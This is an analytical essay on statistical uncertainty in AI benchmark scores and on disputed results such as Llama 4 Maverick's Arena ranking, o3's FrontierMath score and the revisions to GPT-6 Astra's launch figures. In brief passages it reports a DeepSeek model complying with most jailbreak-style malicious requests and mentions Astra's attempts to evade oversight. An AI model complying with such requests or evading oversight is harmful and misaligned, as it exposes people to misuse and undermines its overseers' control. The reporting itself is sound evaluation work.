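The standard error measures how far a score would typically move if the test had contained other questions of the same kind. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. Suppose a model would answer a share p of that pool correctly. Each test question then earns it 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of that result, meaning its average squared distance from p, is

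p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p).

The variances of independent results add up, so the total over n questions has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error (SE) is the square root of this:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or about 3 percentage points. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true level about 95% of the time, so the 95% interval is about plus or minus 6 points, from 71% to 83%. With different prompts, gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80%, which is inside that range, and Epoch AI did not consider the differences statistically significant. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

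The formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in related groups. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems that each appear in ten languages. A model that cannot solve a problem in one language will probably fail in the other nine too. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The standard error tripled on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage.

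### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models take separate tests, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two models near 77% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 4.2 points, so one would have to lead by more than 8 points to rule out chance at the usual 95% level.

This is too strict when both models answer the same questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the analogy of an exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, its difficulty can't explain the gap. A paired comparison therefore uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't favour either, so the uncertainty comes from the questions that only one model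 gets right.

If only A is right on b questions and only B is right on c questions, A's lead is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here are two invented cases in which A answers 158 of the 198 questions correctly and B answers 150:

| | Models rarely disagree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 10 questions | 34 questions |
| Only B is right | 2 questions | 26 questions |
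| A's lead | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Standard error of the lead | 1.7 points | 3.9 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.7 to 7.4 points | −3.6 to 11.7 points |

The scores are identical in both cases, but only the first is good evidence that A is better. A reader can't tell the cases apart without the results for each question, which launch announcements rarely include.

Wang, a researcher at Meta, suggests a rule of thumb for readers who have only the scores, which is to use the standard error of a single model's score as an estimate of the standard error of the paired difference. The two were usually close across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On GPQA Diamond, if each model answered every question once, a model at 77% would therefore need to lead by about 6 points for the lead to be unlikely to be due to chance.

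By the same rule, a model that scores 75% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks needs a lead of about 8 points to exceed what chance would produce. Meta's model led Opus 5 by 1.4 points. On SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 tasks, the required lead is about 2.8 points, and Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.0. Averaging several runs would lower these thresholds somewhat, but Meta's lead would still be weak evidence that its model is better.

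Counting wins across benchmarks doesn't show whether a model's lead is larger than chance would produce. In an example from Miller with invented results, a model called Dreadnought beats one called Galleon by 3.1 points on a programming test and by 2.7 on MGSM, while Galleon wins by 2.5 on a mathematics test. Galleon's lead is the only one that chance cannot easily explain, even though Dreadnought has more wins and larger margins. The mathematics test has 5,000 questions, while the programming test has only 164.

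Longer tests reduce the role of chance, but close rankings remain uncertain. The paper *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public comparison of nine models on MMLU, which is much longer than GPQA Diamond. Nine models form 36 pairs, and if all nine were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would wrongly find a difference in about two pairs on average. After correcting for this, the paper found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could be due to chance.

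### What do repeated runs add?

Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, which Wang calls data noise. The rest comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time, and Wang calls this prediction noise. If V is the variance due to differences between questions, W is the average variance between answers to the same question, and the model answers each question K times, the variance of its average score is

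(V + W/K)/n.

More runs reduce only the second term. Miller calculates the effect for a test of 198 questions, using plausible but invented values for the noise. With one answer per question, two models' scores would have to differ by 13.2 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With ten answers per question, the required difference falls to 7.5 points. Even an unlimited number of runs would lower it only to about 6.6 points.

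Wang found that when two models face the same questions, prediction noise (variation between runs on the same question) is usually greater than data noise (variation from the choice of questions). On HumanEval, a 164-question programming test, an unpaired comparison of single runs can typically distinguish one model's lead from chance only if the gap is about 11 points. Pairing the questions and averaging over many runs reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Epoch AI says that testers usually run benchmarks like GPQA Diamond 8 to 32 times and average the results.

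Some developers run a test several times and report only how much the score varied between runs. This leaves out data noise, the variation that comes from which questions are on the test. Wang imagines two models that each answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Repeated runs would show no variation, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

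Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely token, doesn't solve this either. If the model used to get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time, it now always gets it right, and if it used to get it right 40% of the time, it now always gets it wrong. The score stops changing between runs, but it depends more on which questions are in the test. Miller gives an example in which this triples the part of the variance that extra runs cannot remove.

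### Does the lead hold across tasks?

A lead can be too large for chance to explain and still come mostly from one task. The first section gives Oh's list of what readers expect from a state-of-the-art model. Oh turned three of those expectations into tests.

Oh first counted how often the phrase "state of the art" appears in abstracts at six major AI conferences. Between 2021 and 2025, the number of abstracts containing it more than doubled, from 2,863 to 5,974, but their share fell from 33% to 29% because the conferences grew even faster. In 2025 the share ranged from 20% at ACL, a language conference, to 41% at CVPR, a computer vision conference. The word search also counts papers that merely mention other people's state-of-the-art models, and it misses papers that make the same claim in other words, such as "best performance".

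Oh's tests compare two models task by task. Suppose model A scores 90 on the first of five tasks and 70 on each of the others, while model B scores 72 on the first and 71 on each of the others. A averages 74 and B 71.2, so A leads by 2.8 points. In the table, δ is A's lead on a single task (18 on the first and −1 on each of the others), and k is the number of tasks.

| Test | Formula | A fails at or below | A's result |
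|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Mean of δ ÷ standard deviation of δ | 0.2 | 2.8 ÷ 8.5 = 0.33 |
| Win rate | Tasks that A wins ÷ k | 0.6 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |
| Breakdown point | Fewest tasks whose removal ends A's lead ÷ k | 0.2 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |

A loses four of the five tasks, and without the first task B would lead 71 to 70. A still passes the effect-size test because its average lead only has to exceed a fifth of the typical variation between tasks. With five tasks, an effect size of 0.33 corresponds to a lead of only 0.7 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

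Oh calls a comparison between two models fragile if the leading model fails at least one test. Oh compared every pair among the top 20 models on ten public leaderboards, or among all 14 for time series. The next table shows how often these comparisons were fragile.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Fail effect size | Fail win rate | Fail breakdown point | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
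| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena (tables, predicting a number) | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TabArena (tables, several categories) | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena (tables, two categories) | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
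| TSFM-Bench (time series, absolute error) | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
| TSFM-Bench (time series, squared error) | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

Of the 1,702 pairs, 52% were fragile. The rate was below half on both language-model leaderboards, so the overall figure somewhat overstates the problem for language models, which get the most attention. But leads are more often fragile near the top, where companies claim the state of the art. On HELM MMLU, 53% of comparisons among the top ten models were fragile, compared with 20% among the top 60.

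The two rows for time series cover the same models and data. Squaring the errors gives a few very large ones much more weight, so a single unusual dataset can decide the ranking. Adding tasks doesn't necessarily make comparisons less fragile. When Oh used only seven of MMLU's 57 subjects, 30% of comparisons were fragile, a smaller share than with all 57.

The thresholds are conventions, and stricter ones would make more leads look fragile. Oh replies that they are already lenient. For example, earlier researchers recommended calling a method superior only if it has at least a 75% chance of beating its rival, whereas Oh requires wins on just over 60% of tasks. Lowering Oh's threshold to a bare majority makes little difference, and 35% to 75% of comparisons remain fragile, depending on the leaderboard.

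This answer is only partly convincing. Oh writes that the rate stays above 50% on all ten leaderboards even with the most lenient thresholds, but in Oh's own results for the bare-majority rule, it is below 50% on five of them. Oh also relaxed only one threshold at a time, and a pair that passes the easier test still counts as fragile if it fails either of the other two. The percentages therefore depend on the thresholds Oh chose. In the five-task example, though, calling A better in general would be misleading under any reasonable threshold.

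A fragile lead can still be real. On HELM MMLU, 75% of model pairs differed significantly by a standard paired test, but only 61% passed all three of Oh's tests, so some models had real leads that depended on a minority of subjects. Oh acknowledges that the tests cannot distinguish weak evidence from a benchmark that combines very different skills. A customer who mostly needs the skill in A's first task should still choose A.

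### The best of ten attempts

The calculations so far assume that a developer tests one model and reports the result. Suppose it instead trains ten variants, each with a true level of 77% on GPQA Diamond, tests them all and announces the best score. Each variant has a 10% chance of scoring at least 1.28 standard errors above that level by luck, so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. On average, the best of ten independent results is 1.54 standard errors above the true level. With a standard error of 3 points, that is 4.6 points, so the developer can expect to announce a score of about 81.6%.

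An ordinary error bar doesn't correct for picking the highest-scoring variant, because it is calculated as if the developer hadn't chosen the score for being high. The expected excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.56 standard errors for the best of two to 2.0 for the best of 27 and 2.25 for the best of 50. If the developer tested the winning variant on new questions, its expected score would be 77%.

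The 4.6-point figure depends on each variant's luck being independent. Variants that answer the same 198 questions share some luck, since an easy set of questions helps all of them. If Wang's rule of thumb holds for the variants, about half the variance is shared, and the expected excess falls to about 3.3 points. Real variants also differ in quality, so the best score usually reflects some real improvement as well as luck.

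Selecting the best of many submissions can matter even on a very large test. In 2015, Baidu led on ImageNet by 0.22 percentage points. In a single comparison on 100,000 images, chance would not normally produce a lead of more than about 0.19 points. But the team had made at least 200 submissions. If 200 equally good systems had independent luck, the best would score about 0.18 points above its true level, which is most of Baidu's lead. Baidu's systems were probably similar to one another, which would make the effect of selection smaller.

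Choosing among benchmarks after seeing the scores has much the same effect as choosing among variants, and companies have wide freedom to do it.

### Llama 4 Maverick's two rankings

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes rather than by right answers. A user types any request, sees replies from two anonymous models and picks the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into scores. A model D points ahead of another should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their contests, which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 52% for a lead of 17.

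When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported a score of 1417 for the model on this leaderboard. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version", not to the model that people could download. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, then said in a statement that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was customised to appeal to human voters (reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and added the public version to the leaderboard.

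The public version of Maverick ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Decoder cautioned that the differences between scores were often marginal and that some older models ranked above popular newer ones. Maverick did better on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, where Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models at its release, which is respectable but not state of the art.

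Meta had disclosed that the version was experimental, so the number was not false. The problem was that it appeared beside the public model as evidence of that model's value for money. The episode may also have extended beyond one leaderboard. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a January 2026 interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun's senior position makes this serious testimony, although the quotation doesn't specify which benchmarks were affected.

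### Did private testing inflate the scores?

A few weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the experimental Maverick was one of many versions. They collected contests from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 anonymous models from Meta and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for images. Developers saw the private results, and LMArena published scores only for models that the developers later released. According to the conference version of the paper, one provider tested 27 variants and then made a single model public, which took second place.

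Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to measure how much luck alone could affect its score. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, published a point-by-point reply, arguing that the uncertainty ranges of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. Singh and colleagues argued that a developer can use this noise to get a better ranking by publishing the higher score and hiding the lower one.

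Arena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent simulation results. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

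The scores of the identical copies provide a rough check. Their 95% ranges were about plus or minus 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. Variants face different requests and voters, so their chance errors are mostly independent. The best of ten equally good variants would therefore gain about 17 points by chance, and the best of 27 about 22. More votes would reduce the gain, which makes Arena's 11 points plausible. For the best of ten variants to gain 100 points, their scores would have to vary about six times as much as this noise, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

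Arena considers such differences harmless because it sees the purpose of a benchmark as helping developers find their best model. But the best model on Arena is the one its voters prefer, and a developer can tune a version for those voters without releasing it, as Meta did with Maverick. How much Meta gained from its 27 variants is unknown, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores.

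The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew they could test models privately. Arena answered that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. But in the same reply it promised that a future version of the rules would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear. Most of the paper's lead authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

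Private testing also gives developers more user requests to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data. When the researchers trained a model with a large share of such data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the live leaderboard.

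Willison thought Arena's first public responses missed the main issue. Willison argued that if companies can test dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best, the leaderboard rewards them for gaming it and hides how their other models performed.

### What has Arena changed?

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of withdrawn variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple anonymous variants. Arena gives the developer the results privately and then removes the variants. However, once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

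The main new safeguard is a "preliminary" label. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since 18 September 2025, models tested anonymously before release have carried this label until they receive enough new votes. The older rules in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* simply switched such models to the normal process for public models. Arena originally proposed using a label only for cases with more than ten variants and removing it after 2,000 new votes. The rule it adopted covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

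New votes reduce the effect of selection because they arrive after the developer has made its choice. If a model's first 3,000 votes overstate its score by 11 points and Arena keeps them in the calculation, 2,000 new votes would reduce the excess to about 6.6 points. Using only the new votes would remove the excess at once but widen the uncertainty range.

In July 2025 Arena also changed how it calculates that range, giving less weight to frequent contests so that models with many votes no longer dominate the calculation. This widened the uncertainty ranges and produced more ties, so fewer models hold a place alone.

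The rules now address the Maverick problem more directly. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that by April 2026, a developer that wanted a score on the leaderboard before its model's full release had to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions were identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. This should stop a company from advertising the score of a model that nobody else can use, but the company can still choose its model from 27 candidates.

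## Who checks the claims, and what happens when a check disagrees?

Arena collects the votes itself, so it can check whether a company has swapped models. On most benchmarks, though, the company runs the test, and the public learns of a problem only if someone else repeats the test or compares the published figures. Five kinds of organisation do these checks, and their access differs.

| Checker | Examples | Usual access | Main weakness |
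|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark makers | Epoch AI, ARC Prize | The hidden questions and answers, and some models before release | Developers may fund them, and their tests contain errors |
| Independent evaluators | Artificial Analysis, Vals AI, METR | Mostly models on public sale | They know each model less well than its developer does |
| Government institutes | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute | Some models before release, and private tests of their own | Their governments have an interest in the result |
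| Rival developers | OpenAI testing Anthropic's Claude models | The version that customers get | They sell a competing product |
| Outside researchers | University groups | Public models and published documents | They often can't see how the developer ran its test |

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that governments and charities should pay for permanent testing outside the companies that build the models, because leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years and need replacing. They list RAND among the organisations that already do some of this work, so RAND could benefit from the advice.

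Rival developers do a lot of the checking, although they have the weakest claim to neutrality. For its GPT-6 Astra announcement, OpenAI ran Anthropic's models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, and used Opus 5's answer when Fable 5.1 refused a question. It left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three science tests because they refused most of the questions, and on a hacking test it replaced Fable with Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. In each case OpenAI had to decide whether a rival's refusal counted as a lack of ability. It disclosed these choices in footnotes, and it also published an Artificial Analysis index on which Astra scored lower than Fable 5.1 (61.2 against 65.7).

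### OpenAI's 25% on FrontierMath

The best-documented disagreement between a developer and a checker concerns FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Fortune (2025), Epoch AI said models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2%. In December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved just over 25%.

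OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and the solutions. Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only before the o3 launch. Even then, it did not mention that OpenAI had the solutions.

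This came out in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, but Epoch AI had not done so consistently. Epoch AI replied in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. One reader offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse to put this in writing. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development at all.

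The Decoder quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying he believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on a held-out set, which was still in development. For 50 problems, OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

### Why did Epoch AI get 10%?

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published its own result for the model, a score of about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that o3 came third, behind two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini.

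The 15-point gap is too large to be chance, since it is about four standard errors on the test sizes described below. There were three other explanations.

The first explanation is that OpenAI had tested a different model from the one it released. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI described the released o3 as a version tuned for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 in December, also said the released model was different. All released versions of o3 were smaller than the one ARC Prize had tested.

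OpenAI had also used more compute in its test. At the launch, its research chief Mark Chen had attributed the 25% score to "aggressive test-time compute settings". Glazer pointed out that the announcement gave two scores for o3, one of 25% or more and one of 10% or less. Epoch AI did not know what had produced the higher score, but Glazer was "pretty sure" that the public could not get that performance from the model.

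In a later experiment, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. The model solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% at least once across all 32. The same proportional gain would have taken o3 from 10% to about 16%. A weaker model may gain more than GPT-5 did, but repeated attempts alone probably don't account for a score of 25%.

The third explanation is that the two tests used different problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. This can't be the whole explanation either. A score of 25% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If nearly all of those problems were also in the larger set, as seems likely, a model that solved only the same 45 would still have scored about 15%.

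The model and the budget are therefore probably the main reasons for the gap, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. Epoch AI's result also agrees with the lower score OpenAI had published. OpenAI explained the gap and did not change its figure. The 10% was a better guide for anyone about to pay for o3, because the 25% was evidence of what the model could do in a laboratory with a large budget.

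### Did access to the problems help OpenAI?

Branford and Kraft call the arrangement a scandal and write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That is a fair reaction to the secrecy. The held-out problems provide some evidence on the separate question of whether the access raised OpenAI's scores.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes which FrontierMath problems and solutions OpenAI had by 2026. The benchmark then had 290 problems in its three lower difficulty tiers and 48 in Tier 4, which is research-level mathematics. OpenAI had all the lower-tier problems and the solutions to 237 of them, plus 28 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. If OpenAI's models had learned from this material, they should do worse on the rest.

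| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 |

The two differences point in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen. It solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

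There is no sign of a large advantage, but the held-out sets are too small to rule out a moderate one. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the difference runs from scores about 5 points higher on the held-out problems to 25 points lower. The test also can't settle what happened in December 2024, because it came more than a year after the o3 claim and involved different models.

Secrecy also makes it hard for readers to judge whether FrontierMath's format favors models, a problem an outside critic raised in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The benchmark uses only problems whose answer is a number or another short expression, because these are easy to grade, and models may be much better at them than at writing proofs. Epoch AI has published 12 of the problems.

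### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch AI released a second version, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that this reduced the benchmark from 350 problems to 338, and that 42% of the originals had contained errors, a higher share than the notice had given.

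Both of o3's scores therefore came from a test with many faulty questions. The errors may also have led Epoch AI to underestimate what models could do. In the GPT-5 experiment, it counted the problems that any model had ever solved, which came to 57% of the benchmark, and estimated that the models of the time could solve less than 70%. The later review found no errors in 57% of the problems in the lower tiers. The match may be a coincidence, since nobody has shown that these are the same problems. But a model cannot get credit for a correct solution when the stored answer is wrong, so some of the problems that looked too hard were probably faulty.

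According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, scores rose across the board after the audit and the ranking stayed broadly the same. Epoch AI keeps the old version online under a separate name. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on Tier 4 came from the old version and GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% came from the new one, so the two scores can't be compared directly.

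Tier 4 now has 41 unpublished problems, so each is worth 2.4 percentage points. In OpenAI's September table, Astra's score corresponds to 40 solved problems. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 each solved 36, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and Opus 5 solved 30. The benchmark has almost no room left for higher scores, less than two years after o3's 25% on it caused a sensation.

Epoch AI's next test avoids the dispute over access. It uses 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026, so no developer can obtain the answers in advance. A computer checks each proof in the formal language Lean. The remaining risk is that a problem was mistranslated into Lean. Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of the problems and acknowledges that there may be mistakes.

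### The US government tests DeepSeek

A government institute that contests a company's standing has better resources and a more obvious motive. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it presented as comparable to OpenAI's o1 and far cheaper to use. On 30 September CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that disputed their reputation for quality and low price.

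CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one of the American models cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

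The report also included security tests, in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. This is a serious finding, but it isn't evidence of how good DeepSeek's models are at mathematics or programming.

The capability results call for caution for two reasons. First, the evaluation came out of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced it as proof that "American AI dominates". An agency can test honestly and still choose comparisons that favour the answer its minister wants. Second, DeepSeek claimed in January that R1 matched o1, but CAISI's strongest comparison was with GPT-5, which came out in August. The result is good evidence that DeepSeek trailed the American frontier in the autumn of 2025, but it does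 not show that R1 had failed to match o1 in January.

The price comparison has a similar limit. CAISI's 35% is an average over the tasks it chose, and a customer with different tasks could get the opposite result. DeepSeek's prices and the 35% can both be accurate, because a model with a low price per token can still cost more per finished task if it generates more tokens or fails more often.

### Five results that changed after a launch

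OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, took it down, and put it back later that afternoon. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a Fortune report, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the results of five tests had changed. Some then changed again. The last column of the table shows the results on OpenAI's page as of 5 September.

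| Test and model | First version | Revised version | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
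| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The revised version was online when most people could first open the page. In it, Astra led Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath by 19.6 points, up from 9.8, and Sol's hallucination rate was 4.7 times Astra's, up from 2.9 times. Constantin concluded that the pattern of edits "runs mostly one way".

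The full list doesn't support that. Of the eight numbers, four changed in Astra's favour and four against it. Sol's higher ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement look smaller, and both HealthBench changes helped Anthropic. By 5 September OpenAI had reversed all the large changes. The three that remained were gains of 0.2 points for Astra and of 1.5 and 1.9 points for Anthropic's models.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Noise is a plausible source of the differences, since Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points on FrontierMath amounts to four problems out of 41. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI replaced one result with another and then changed it back.

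OpenAI's explanations of Sol's ExploitBench scores are hard to reconcile. It told Forlini that it might restore the original score of 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy, which would make the higher score unrealistic. It did restore the 5.5%, but described it in a footnote as an artefact of a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face, which would make the lower score the unrealistic one.

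Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, when the model's settings and the grading are still changing. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, were more suspicious, saying a company can quickly rerun a test under different conditions to get a better number, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". They also found that the system card had almost no details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions.

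That missing detail makes the hallucination figure hard to interpret. OpenAI lists the test under alignment and describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" that counts misleading claims a model makes about its own abilities. If this is the same test, the 4.2% rate doesn't measure how often Astra gets facts wrong. On Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for Sol. Both tests point to an improvement, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure could easily think the problem was nearly solved.

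The evidence that OpenAI set out to deceive is weak. A better complaint is that its page has 17 footnotes but no list of revisions, so nobody could have reconstructed what happened without the archived copies. Chen would like companies to state what has changed in a test whenever they revise a result, which Epoch AI does in a few lines in its FrontierMath changelog.

### Who controls the published number?

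The outcome of a dispute depends largely on who publishes the score. Epoch AI runs FrontierMath and publishes its scores, so it could correct the problems, rescore the models and label the old version, even though OpenAI owns the core problems. ARC Prize could publish two scores for each model, and LMArena could add the public version of Llama 4 Maverick to its leaderboard. OpenAI couldn't change SWE-bench Pro, which belongs to Scale AI, so it withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

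An outside check has less effect when the number is on the developer's own page. OpenAI left o3's 25% unchanged. It reversed most of its Astra revisions, but decided itself which figures to restore. A checker can publish a different number, but readers then have to find it.

### Do corrections reach the same readers?

Judging from the coverage of these disputes, corrections often get less attention than the original claims. OpenAI's 25% claim for o3 appeared in December 2024, and Epoch AI published its lower result in April 2025. OpenAI's launch had also included the lower score, but news coverage focused on the 25%. Branford and Kraft count journalists among the users of benchmarks because journalists draw on published scores and so help to spread them.

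In OpenAI's table for the Astra launch, for example, Astra's and Sol's ARC-AGI-3 scores appear in the same row, and only a footnote discloses that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness. The Next Web (2026) repeated the comparison without mentioning the harness. A second article on the same site, *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath* (Stan, 2026), repeated the claim that Astra had reached human parity on the test. The caveat in its headline was about the model's attempts to evade oversight, not the harness.

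Unusually, The Next Web then published an article about the two harnesses in which Constantin named both pieces as having missed the difference. Constantin also credited The New Stack, another technology site, with printing the two harness scores side by side the day after the launch.

Corrections can also go out of date. Constantin wrote that Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score had "settled at 83%", the figure in Forlini's report of 4 September. OpenAI's page showed 87.8% again by the next day. Anyone who relied on the article about the corrections would have had a score almost five points too low for Anthropic's model.

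Other corrections are exaggerated when they are reported. The Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan) covered the revisions in *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026), roughly "OpenAI's GPT-6 caught cheating on benchmarks". In a subheading, the outlet accused OpenAI of weakening Fable 5.1 by hand. The article did report that OpenAI had restored the hallucination figures, but Forlini's evidence showed changed numbers and poor explanations, not cheating.

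These few articles were chosen because they deal with disputed claims, so they can't show how often the press gets such claims right. They do suggest that mistakes persist because every outlet gets the same number on launch day, while a correction arrives later, takes longer to explain and may itself be revised.

### When the checkers disagree

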